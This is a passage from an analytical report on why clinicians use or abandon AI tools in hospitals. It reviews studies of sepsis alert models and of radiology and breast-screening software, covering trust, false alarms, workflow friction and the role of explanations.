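These figures are impressive, but an evaluation may be a single careless click, and "confirmed" means only that a clinician agreed with the alert. Speed also matters, since research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Clinicians had evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three. They kept answering alerts even though they did not confirm most of them, so false alarms don't inevitably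 teach people to ignore a tool. Doctors may think alerts are worth checking when roughly two in five are correct, whereas a breast radiologist may not think so when only one mark in 19 is correct.

TREWS gives a form of explanation by listing the patient's measurements on its page and putting a star beside those that mattered most to the score. To choose them, the software replaces each value with the average for all patients and calculates how much the predicted risk changes.

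Researchers disagree about how much the stars contributed. In the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Kathleen Blake, an adviser there, credits the tool's developers with opening the "black box" and reports their suggestion that clinicians adopted it for this reason. The clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed did not think understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the stars. Both accounts could be partly right, since a doctor with no interest in the model may still find a list of abnormal values a convenient place to start. Every user saw the same page, so the interviews cannot show what would have happened without it.

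The timing of the alerts may have helped more. At the clinicians' request, the developers delayed each alert until the patient's record showed that an organ was failing, so that doctors could verify the problem at the bedside. Duke's nurses similarly waited for more results. In both hospitals, staff gave up some early warning to get evidence they could check.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. This is far simpler than Duke's neural network, but the formula was proprietary. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the tool needed no FDA review and that little information about its performance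 was public.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of a sepsis prediction model in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that its AUC was only 0.63. The model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

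One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. A later Michigan study, described in the university's 2024 announcement, suggested that the model's predictions may partly reflect doctors' own suspicions. The Duke doctor who kept getting calls after ordering blood cultures had guessed much the same about Sepsis Watch.

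The 12% of alerts that were correct here and the 38% for TREWS are not exactly comparable, because the Michigan researchers applied a fixed definition of sepsis, while the TREWS figure relied on clinicians' judgments. The Epic model could also do better in a hospital that organized its response carefully. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes how staff at one such hospital identified every step and person involved in sepsis care before they switched the warnings on. They randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to standard care or to care with the warnings, and after five months they judged it unethical to withhold the warnings from other patients. The article is weaker evidence than an independent trial because the people who ran the project wrote it.

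### Learning what a tool is good for

Most clinicians at Duke and Johns Hopkins did not understand the models, but they formed opinions about when to rely on them. Those interviewed by Henry and colleagues watched how TREWS behaved with different kinds of patient, listened to colleagues and department heads, and asked the developers questions. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his own. Several wrongly assumed that TREWS checked whether values crossed fixed limits, as the older alert had done. TREWS uses learned combinations of risk factors, but the misunderstanding did not stop them from using it.

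At Duke, one nurse believed that the software searched the notes for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Mistakes like these can do harm. A nurse who thinks the software reads notes may assume it has accounted for a symptom recorded only there. A doctor who thinks TREWS checks fixed limits may worry too little about a patient whose values all fall just within those limits.

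What staff learned also depended on which patients they saw. A heart intensive care nurse at Duke trusted Sepsis Watch because patients it had flagged later arrived on her unit. Patients it had flagged wrongly were less likely to end up there. An emergency doctor remembered two patients who went to intensive care without any call, and several calls about people who had only a flare-up of lung disease. The nurses trusted the tool more than the doctors did, and the programme's managers had given the nurses data on its success. Several doctors asked for such feedback, especially about cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. Some clinicians at Johns Hopkins likewise said they would act on earlier alerts if a patient whose alert they had dismissed turned out to have sepsis.

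### What has changed by 2026

Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, and each hospital can tune it on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

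| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, for correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new model had a higher positive predictive value than the old one in every health system, where the old one's was between 7% and 14%. But at least 74% of the patients the new model flagged did not have sepsis. Alert thresholds also differ between systems. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but fall well short of one at Emory, so a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn how to interpret the scores. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version in August 2025.

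*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a recent study of acute care, begins from the same barriers that Duke faced: lack of trust, disrupted work and too many alerts. In an early 2026 *Scientific American* article, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, recalled an elderly woman with very low blood pressure whose record showed a sepsis alert. The nurse in charge told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and it might collect in her lungs. A doctor overheard and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

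The woman may well have had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment the hospital had attached to the alert, so an explanation of the alert would not have resolved this dispute. By contrast, Melissa Beebe, a nurse in California, complained that alerts from a chest sensor reported changes in vital signs without specifics, so she often followed up alarms that led nowhere. These are individual recollections, gathered while nurses were protesting about AI and staffing, and they can't show how common such cases are.

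### Can a go-between replace an explanation?

A nurse who relays alerts to doctors can discard obvious errors, choose a good moment to call, answer questions about the patient and follow up on treatment, none of which a list of the factors behind an alert can do. Doctors at Duke said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person on the phone. One compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers information and passes it to the right people, and thought the hospital would need her until it found a way to do this through the computer.

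None of the studies reports how much time this took, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that a chart review and call take ten minutes of the nurse's time and two of the doctor's. If one red card in five is correct, nurses spend 50 minutes and doctors ten for each patient with sepsis, including patients whose sepsis the doctor had already recognized. Duke later dropped the call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, but a nurse still had to read the chart to find out.

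The benefit also depends on whether the go-between filters the alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital, told *Scientific American* that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team there are false. That would make them right more often than Duke's red cards were, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams.

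Nurses who relay alerts to doctors are a weaker substitute for an explanation when the score is high and the chart looks normal, because neither the nurse nor the doctor can tell whether the software has detected something early or made a mistake. A list of the factors behind the score might help if it showed a combination of small changes, but it could just as easily list normal values and tell the doctor nothing useful. Sandhu and colleagues found that even doctors who distrusted an alert sometimes watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

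## Why do clinicians stop using tools that hospitals have installed?

At Duke, a nurse phoned the doctor when a patient's sepsis score rose. Without such follow-up, a clinician who loses patience with a tool can stop opening its results. Nobody has to approve or record that decision, so researchers know much less about it than about disagreements over single results.

Clinicians may stop using a tool because it is opaque, meaning they cannot tell why it gave its results, or because of workflow friction, the extra time, clicks, delays and interruptions it adds to their work. A hospital might respond to opacity by paying for heat maps or written reasons, but to reduce friction it would do better to speed up the software and put its results in the ordinary image viewer.

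If clinicians stop using a tool because it doesn't explain its results, they should return once it gives reasons, even if the results are as slow to open as before. If they stop because the results are slow to open, they should return once the results open quickly, even without reasons, and they should skip the tool most often on busy days. A trial could test both ideas by giving reasons to only some radiologists, then showing half of each group the results in the usual viewer and making the other half open a separate window.

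Researchers have mostly relied on interviews, in which clinicians mention several causes at once, including opacity, friction, errors, results that do not answer the clinical question, and legal worries. A hospital may also lose a tool when funding ends, whatever clinicians think of it.

### A chest CT tool in Brisbane

Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed one commercial tool at a large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, from a year before its launch to a year after. The tool used several neural networks to highlight possible abnormalities in more than one organ on chest CT scans. Radiologists received its results as additional sets of images. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and liked it.

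The researchers held 43 interviews of about 40 minutes each: 16 before the launch, 9 during the eight-week launch and 18 afterwards. They spoke to consultants (senior specialists), registrars (doctors training to be radiologists) and radiographers, who take the scans.

Before the launch, staff hoped the tool would ease a heavy workload. One registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". A consultant who had used other commercial tools was warier, and thought staff could spend all day on unimportant marks.

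The launch went badly. One registrar remembered a single meeting that announced the tool, and a radiographer said that most colleagues had not been told about it. The vendor gave a demonstration, but not everyone attended. Radiologists found extra images and tables at the end of each scan and did not know what to do with them. One registrar called the tool's marks "a splatter approach", and a consultant wanted something as simple as a traffic light. Technical problems kept use low, so the researchers learned little at this stage about how useful the tool was.

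A year later, opinions of the tool had divided. One consultant usually ignored its results because of having to verify "each little dot". Another complained that it had circled faeces in a bend of the colon. A third compared it to a registrar whose clever ideas were all wrong. The results did not always appear, and the order of the image sets varied between scanners. One consultant held back finished reports for hours in case the tool's results arrived after signing.

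Other radiologists used the tool as a final check. One turned to it for complex scans with many findings, and another looked for nodules first and then compared them with the tool's. A consultant who used the tool's marks as prompts went back to the normal scan to interpret them, because the tool's images hid some details. But radiologists who leave the tool until last can end up barely using it. One consultant usually wrote the report before looking at the tool's results and tended not to change it afterwards.

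### What the counts of barriers can show

Naicker and colleagues also counted everything in the interviews that they classed as a barrier to using the tool or an enabler (something that helped). The last two rows show their totals divided by the number of interviews.

| | Year before | Launch | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Barriers in the organization | 26 | 14 | 18 |
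| Barriers in the technology | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| Barriers in clinicians' trust and role | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Enablers per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Barriers per interview peaked during the launch and then fell, while enablers per interview rose throughout. The total number of barriers rose after the launch because there were more interviews. Of the 33 enablers in the last period, 22 concerned the technology, mainly because staff had adapted it for use as a second check.

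Like the tallies from the interviews in Amsterdam and Zurich, these counts measure what people mentioned, which may not be what made them stop. The interview questions followed a framework with set topics, such as technology and organization, which probably influenced what came up. Only nine people gave more than one interview, so the trend is partly a comparison of different people. The technology category combines wrong marks, slow results, clutter and poor links with other software, so its count does not separate the tool's errors from problems with using it. The researchers did not report usage logs, so the study does not show how many radiologists stopped opening the results.

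Naicker and colleagues argue that poor planning made the technical problems more frustrating, and that early distrust persisted even after the tool improved. The second claim is uncertain, because they also report that problems with accuracy, reliability and speed remained unresolved a year after the launch. If the tool was still making many mistakes, the radiologists had reason to keep distrusting it. Staffing had also improved and the backlog had shrunk, so the hospital needed the tool less than when it planned the launch.

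In the published interview excerpts, staff complain about how many marks there were, how often they were wrong and when they arrived. Hardly anyone asks why the software made a particular mark. One registrar objected that it "just gives you pictures with circles", but wanted to know what the pictures were for. Naicker and colleagues still name interpretability as a condition for lasting use. The quotations are a selection, and some radiologists may have wanted reasons without saying so, but a consultant who can see that a circle surrounds faeces can reject it without an explanation.

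Chest radiologists at Urbanside also had a CT tool that drew circles without explaining them, yet one of them phoned the technician when it failed. Opacity alone therefore can't explain why a consultant in Brisbane called the tool there "clutter". The Urbanside radiologists could open their results with a click and had used the tool for years. However, the two hospitals had different products and may have had different rates of false marks, so the comparison does not show that the effort of opening results made the difference.

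### Chest tools in English hospitals

English radiologists had similar complaints about a tool that was easier to install. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) covers five departments that took part in a randomized trial of a tool that marked possible abnormalities on chest X-rays ordered by general practitioners. On randomly chosen days, the tool also moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate reading. At one hospital, IT staff only had to add a column to the work list that showed "yes" or "no" for an abnormality. The study draws on 34 interviews with hospital staff, 11 before the tool arrived and 23 after.

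Radiologists and radiographers worried that the tool marked too many X-rays as abnormal and would lead to more CT scans. They also pointed out that it lacked the patient's history, age and ethnicity. One radiologist said it could only report "a blob there". A heat map would not supply the missing information, just as it would not have with the scars that misled the French mammography tool.

Some doubts were about whether the tool would save time, rather than about the quality of its results. One department had 13 radiographers who could report on X-rays and already offered same-day CT scans, so the tool could hardly speed up its work. Another department had too few CT slots, and a radiologist there expected that faster scans for some patients would only delay others.

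Interviewees had reservations about the tool, but the interviews do not show that anyone stopped using it. Two other hospitals had decided not to deploy it, but the researchers had ethics approval only for sites that deployed it, so they may have missed the strongest objections.

When the tool flagged an abnormality, radiographers tended to go along with it even if they suspected the flag was false, because they remained responsible for the report. Fear of blame did not make staff ignore the tool. In Brisbane, legal worry added to the workload because one consultant believed radiologists must comment on anything that appears on the screen.

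Clinicians can wait a long time before they have a tool to accept or ignore. In 2023, NHS England gave £21 million to 66 Trusts, the organizations that run its hospitals, for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, report that Trusts were due to start using the tools in December 2023. The first did so in May 2024. The tools were in use at 24 Trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025.

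The delays came from contracts, queries and legal challenges from losing suppliers, local approval procedures, and connecting the software to hospital computer systems. Staff with heavy workloads also had little time for training. None of this depended on whether the software could explain its results. The 23 Trusts without a working tool in June 2025 should not be counted as places where clinicians had rejected one.

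The tools arrived too late for the evaluators to study how staff used them. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) leaves that question to a second phase. The protocol for that phase, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, includes staff experience and costs.

Hospitals may also lose a tool because its funding was temporary. Stavropoulou and colleagues note that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on value for money, found too little evidence for routine use of AI on chest X-rays from general practice. It recommended that hospitals pay for such tools through companies, research or other funds outside the core NHS budget. A tool funded this way could be withdrawn when the money runs out, even if radiologists like it.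 Neither the Brisbane study nor the five-site English study reports such a case, and Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* describes new money for the English programme. Cost did matter to one Brisbane consultant, who would have been indifferent to a free tool but saw no value in an expensive one that made more work.

### Poor fit with the clinical question

Even an accurate tool can give clinicians little reason to open it. For *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) spent 67 hours observing chest X-ray work in Denmark and Kenya. Radiologists at two Danish hospitals had access to several chest CT tools, and staff at a Kenyan hospital had tried one that checked chest X-rays for selected findings. Of the 18 radiologists studied, 13 had some experience with AI, but only one, a senior Danish radiologist and self-described technology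 enthusiast, used it daily.

The researchers wanted to design a new tool, not to explain why radiologists neglected the existing ones, and some radiologists may have had no suitable tool for their daily work. The radiologists' comments still suggest some reasons. One who had evaluated a chest X-ray tool said it did not save time when findings were obvious. Another read X-rays taken after surgery, where a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is common and easy to see, and expected little from software that detected it. The same software could help a general radiologist with a long queue by moving a dangerous case forward.

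Zając and colleagues report that AI second opinions on every X-ray, for a fixed set of diseases, had created a lot of extra work for some participants. They estimate that radiologists took between 30 seconds and five minutes to deal with a simple X-ray, which leaves little time to open another window and make another decision. Radiologists wanted help with other tasks, such as comparing a nodule with earlier images, measuring the heart or checking a finished report for omissions.

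The Kenyan hospital that tried the chest tool also had a computer system, without AI, that let staff mark X-rays as urgent. Staff marked every X-ray that way, although almost none were urgent, so the radiologists stopped using the label to decide what to read first. They understood what "urgent" meant, but the label no longer helped them choose between cases. Clinicians can stop using a diagnostic tool for the same reason if it marks too many cases.

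A result can also be useless because it arrives too late. Zając and colleagues describe an American hospital's software for deciding whether to admit emergency patients with heart problems. It needed blood test values that reached the computer after a doctor had made the decision, so explaining its results would not have made it useful.

The same authors summarize a 2020 study in which Beede and colleagues evaluated a tool for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in 11 Thai clinics. The model, trained in the United States, performed poorly on local data because of social and environmental factors, and the planned way of using it did not fit the routines of the clinics and their patients. An explanation might have helped staff notice a mistake, but it would not have made the model suit the clinics.

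### Would reasons have removed the complaints?

| Place | Tool | Reasons for disuse, doubt or delay | Would an explanation have removed them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane | Marks on chest CT scans | False marks, extra images, late or missing results, little training, legal worry | Partly: it might speed up checks, but the images and delays would remain |
| Five English departments | Marks and priority for chest X-rays | False alarms, missing patient information, little to gain where reports were fast, too few CT slots | Mostly no |
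| English national programme | Several functions for chest X-rays and CT scans | Late start because of contracts, approvals and computer links | No |
| Denmark and Kenya | Tools for chest CT, chest X-rays and mammograms | Obvious findings, extra work, little help with the hardest tasks | Mostly no |
| Thailand | Screening for diabetic eye disease | Poor performance on local data, poor fit with clinic routines | No |

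The judgements in the last column are inferred from the complaints, because none of these projects compared the same tool with and without explanations. Most of the evidence is also self-reported, and clinicians may find it easier to complain about clicks than to admit they do not understand a result. Even so, friction and errors explain the complaints much better than opacity does.

### How an unexplained error adds to the work

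Errors, opacity and friction are not fully separate causes, because clinicians have to check errors, and a reason can make a check shorter or longer. The extra time that a tool adds to one scan is roughly:

extra time = time to open the results + number of marks × time to check each mark

Suppose a radiologist reads 30 chest scans a day. For each scan, the tool's results take 30 seconds to open and include five marks that take 20 seconds each to check. The tool then adds 130 seconds per scan, or 65 minutes a day.

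| Change to the tool | Extra time per day |
|---|---|
| None | 65 minutes |
| Results open at once | 50 minutes |
| Reasons cut the time per check from 20 to 10 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Half as many marks | 40 minutes |

In this example, showing reasons saves more time than making the tool open faster, and as much as halving the number of marks. But if the radiologist spends 10 seconds reading each reason, the benefit disappears. With a tool that made one mark per scan and took a minute to open, reasons would save only 5 minutes a day, while instant results would save 30. A hospital can measure these times before it decides what to fix.

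Some errors take far more than 20 seconds to resolve. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of software that prioritized chest X-rays in the NHS, quotes a radiologist who said the tool sometimes wrongly flagged young people's hila, the areas where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. The radiologist would otherwise have called these X-rays normal, but saved them and asked a colleague to look. If the tool had indicated what looked abnormal, the radiologist might have been able to dismiss the flag alone.

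Radiologists may also check the areas a tool leaves unmarked. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, an exploratory experiment, they seemed to double-check both marked and unmarked areas on top of their own reading, which made them slower. The model also produced many false positives, so the experiment cannot show how much time they would have spent with a more accurate one.

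*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of radiologists who read brain scans remotely with a tool that detects bleeding. Of the 65 respondents, 22 thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, and only about one in ten said it shortened their reading time. They were much more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with them. If radiologists trust a tool only when it agrees with them, it can reassure them but will rarely catch what they missed, and they still have to deal with its alarms.

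Friction in using a tool can also keep clinicians from learning which marks they can safely dismiss. In Brisbane, staff rotated often, training was thin and the results did not always appear. Many radiologists used the tool only occasionally and had little chance to learn how it behaved, so each unexplained mark took longer to judge than it might have after a few months of regular use.

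## Does the AI's place in breast screening change how radiologists use it?

Radiologists in Brisbane could skip their chest tool's results and sign the report anyway. Breast screening programmes leave less to individual choice, because they have rules about who reads each mammogram and what happens when two readers disagree. How a programme fits AI into those rules affects whether a radiologist sees an unexplained result and whether she has to respond to it.

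Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. The second radiologist knows the first one's verdict in unblinded double reading, which the Skåne region of southern Sweden uses, but not in blinded double reading. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration. In Sweden, two radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting and decide together, while in Serbia and Singapore it goes to a third radiologist.

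In double reading, the second radiologist finds cancers that the first one misses. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In the Norwegian data behind *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, 23% of the cancers found by screening had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists. But double reading takes a lot of work, since more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

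### Where the AI can enter

| Place of the AI | What the radiologist sees, and when | What a disagreement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Marks during reading | Symbols on suspicious areas, from the start or after a first look | Nothing formal, since she decides herself |
| Check after reading | An alert, only if she calls a highly suspicious examination normal | She must accept or reject the alert |
| Independent second reader | Nothing while she reads | A consensus meeting or third radiologist decides |
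| Triage to one or two readers | A risk score or separate work list, before she opens the images | Nothing formal, but a high score brings in a second radiologist |
| Removal of low-risk cases | Nothing, because no radiologist opens the images | No disagreement can arise |

Programmes can combine these arrangements, and the two largest studies both did.

### A risk score before the images

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI both to triage examinations and to mark suspicious areas on the images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and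 two read those with a score of 10.

The radiologist saw the score in her work list and on the image monitor, so she knew it before she had formed a view. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, and Lång and colleagues describe a fixed order in which the radiologist read the images first without the marks and then with them. They withheld marks from the other 70% or so of examinations because the marks might have disturbed the reading or led to more false positives. A special label identified the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the result was an obvious false positive.

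The researchers expected the score to bias the radiologists and wanted to use that bias. They reasoned that a radiologist who knows cancer is rare in a list will recall fewer healthy women, and that one who knows it is common will miss fewer cancers. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 examinations with a score of 10, but in only about one of every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The score came without an explanation, but it indicated roughly how likely cancer was, which a mark alone does not.

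Radiologists sometimes went against the AI's score. They were instructed to recall the 490 women in the riskiest 1%, but recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Some of the other 301 (61%) presumably had obvious false positives, such as old scars, but only follow-up could show whether any of them had cancer. Among the 36,815 women with lower scores of 1 to 9, radiologists reading alone recalled 440, including 114 who had reported symptoms such as a lump. They found 36 cancers among the 440.

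In the interim analysis, screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard-reading group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The researchers had decided before the trial that reading with AI would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly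 rules out an increase above 20% but does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. About two-thirds of the rise came from extra cancers found at screening and one-third from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed the women who had them. The interim analysis raised this concern because radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (which have not spread from where they began) with AI and 38 without. But Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in situ ones, so overdiagnosis is less likely to explain the whole gain.

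The trial has limits as evidence about how radiologists behave. All 16 readers in the interim analysis worked in one unit, and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. They used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. They also knew which group they were reading, because they rolled a die before each session to choose it. The AI group differed from the other group in the number of readers, the visible score and the marks, so the results cannot show what each of these contributed.

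### An alert after a normal verdict

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every examination. The software labelled some examinations as normal in the work list. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert called the "safety net" highlighted the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to decide whether to change her verdict.

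The safety net appeared for 3,959 examinations, or 1.5% of those read with AI. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, about 27%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the women recalled had breast cancer. That is about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them without the alert.

The German radiologists saw few alerts and had to respond to each one, whereas Urbanside's breast radiologists saw marks on many examinations and could dismiss them at a glance. The German radiologists also had to commit to a verdict before an alert appeared, so it could not influence their first reading. But committing to a verdict can also make people reluctant to change their minds. Radiologists rejected 2,882 alerts, and without follow-up for interval cancers, nobody can tell how many of those rejections were wrong.

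Radiologists also overrode the AI when it labelled examinations normal. Consensus meetings discussed 8,032 of these examinations and recalled 1,905 women. The radiologists' doubts rarely proved right, as about one in 95 of these recalls found a cancer, compared with more than one in three of the recalls that followed an accepted alert. But the recalls did find cancer in 20 women.

The study was not randomized, and radiologists chose whether to open each examination with the AI viewer. At least one of the two readers did so for 260,739 women. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 of these women, against 5.7 for the rest, and asked slightly fewer of them to return (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). The software had labelled 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, but only 53.3% in the other group, so radiologists seem to have used the viewer more often for easier cases. The researchers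 adjusted for this and for differences between readers, but adjustment cannot remove every effect of such choices. The acceptance rate also comes from radiologists who had chosen to use the AI, and those required to use it might have rejected more alerts.

### The AI as a separate reader

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and the AI independently assessed the same mammograms from 55,581 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's result while they read. An examination that the AI scored above the threshold went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had called it normal. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one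 radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

Disagreements with the AI therefore went to the meeting. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examined how the meetings handled them. The first two columns of figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

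| Who flagged the examination | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

In meetings, radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by one radiologist, yet they found twice as many cancers per flag in the AI group. *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, in Radiology Business, treats this as a sign that radiologists trust people more than software even when the software performs better.

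That interpretation may be right, but the figures do not prove it. Radiologists at the meetings may have picked out the few AI flags that pointed to something visible and correctly rejected the rest. The high cancer rate among the women they recalled would then reflect good selection, and recalling more women might have found hardly any more cancers. Counting how many of the women they did not recall later developed an interval cancer would test this, and Dembrower and colleagues planned to do so once enough time had passed.

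The missing explanation may matter more when radiologists meet to discuss a flagged examination than when they first read the images. A radiologist who flags an examination can tell her colleagues what worried her. When only the AI flags it, nobody can explain the flag, and both radiologists have already called the images normal. But at the meeting, two people look at an examination that would otherwise have gone no further, and they can question the AI's result, which a busy reader might not stop to do.

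The hospital controls how often this happens by setting the threshold at which the AI flags a mammogram. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital prepared to replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with the AI, and reports that staff raised the threshold as an issue. If it is too high, cancers may never reach a meeting. If it is too low, meetings fill up with false alarms, and radiologists may begin to treat AI flags as routine.

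### What radiologists say after using AI

Engström and Viberg Johansson (2024), in *Humans think outside the pixels*, interviewed seven radiologists who had worked on the Stockholm trial. The radiologists were generally positive about the AI and felt comfortable with results that were ambiguous or wrong. They did not think it undermined their profession, but they preferred it as a complement to their own reading rather than an independent reader. According to Uppsala University's *New study on radiologists' experiences of using AI to detect breast cancer* (2024), the study is small and comes from one workplace, but it is valuable because the participants had used the tool for a year.

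Their preference is interesting because the trial had used the AI as an independent reader, and the hospital then went further and had it replace the second radiologist. Before the change, Gerigoorian and colleagues held sessions with ten staff at the same hospital, including three breast radiologists and three radiographers, to discuss what it would mean. The staff feared that a single radiologist would feel more pressure, knowing that nobody else would catch a mistake by the AI. They also named automation bias as a risk.

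The staff were also concerned, apart from the software's accuracy, that symptoms could be missed. Radiographers write down symptoms that women report, such as a lump, and when two radiologists read an examination, either can notice the note. The AI does not take over that part of the second reader's work, so the hospital planned to have radiographers flag these women's examinations for a special list. The staff also worried that younger radiologists would get less practice, and suggested letting them read examinations in parallel without their verdicts counting.

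These were predictions about the new arrangement, although the staff already knew the AI from the trial. They said people had become less reluctant to accept it as they gained experience. The study does not show whether the pressure they feared appeared once the second radiologist was gone. The Stockholm radiologists had not worked with low-risk labels, so the best evidence on those still comes from MASAI and PRAIM, where readers continued to recall some women despite reassuring scores.

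Radiologists in Singapore described a drawback of seeing the AI's result directly. Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, interviewed ten who had used AI for between 6 and 18 months. One said that when the AI flagged a case that had seemed normal, "I feel obliged to investigate more". Others said that it flagged changes left by surgery or radiotherapy and could not compare new images with old ones. Radiologists in France and at Urbanside made the same complaints. Radiologists who feel obliged to investigate a flag do look more closely, but much of that scrutiny may go to healthy tissue.

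### What radiologists expect

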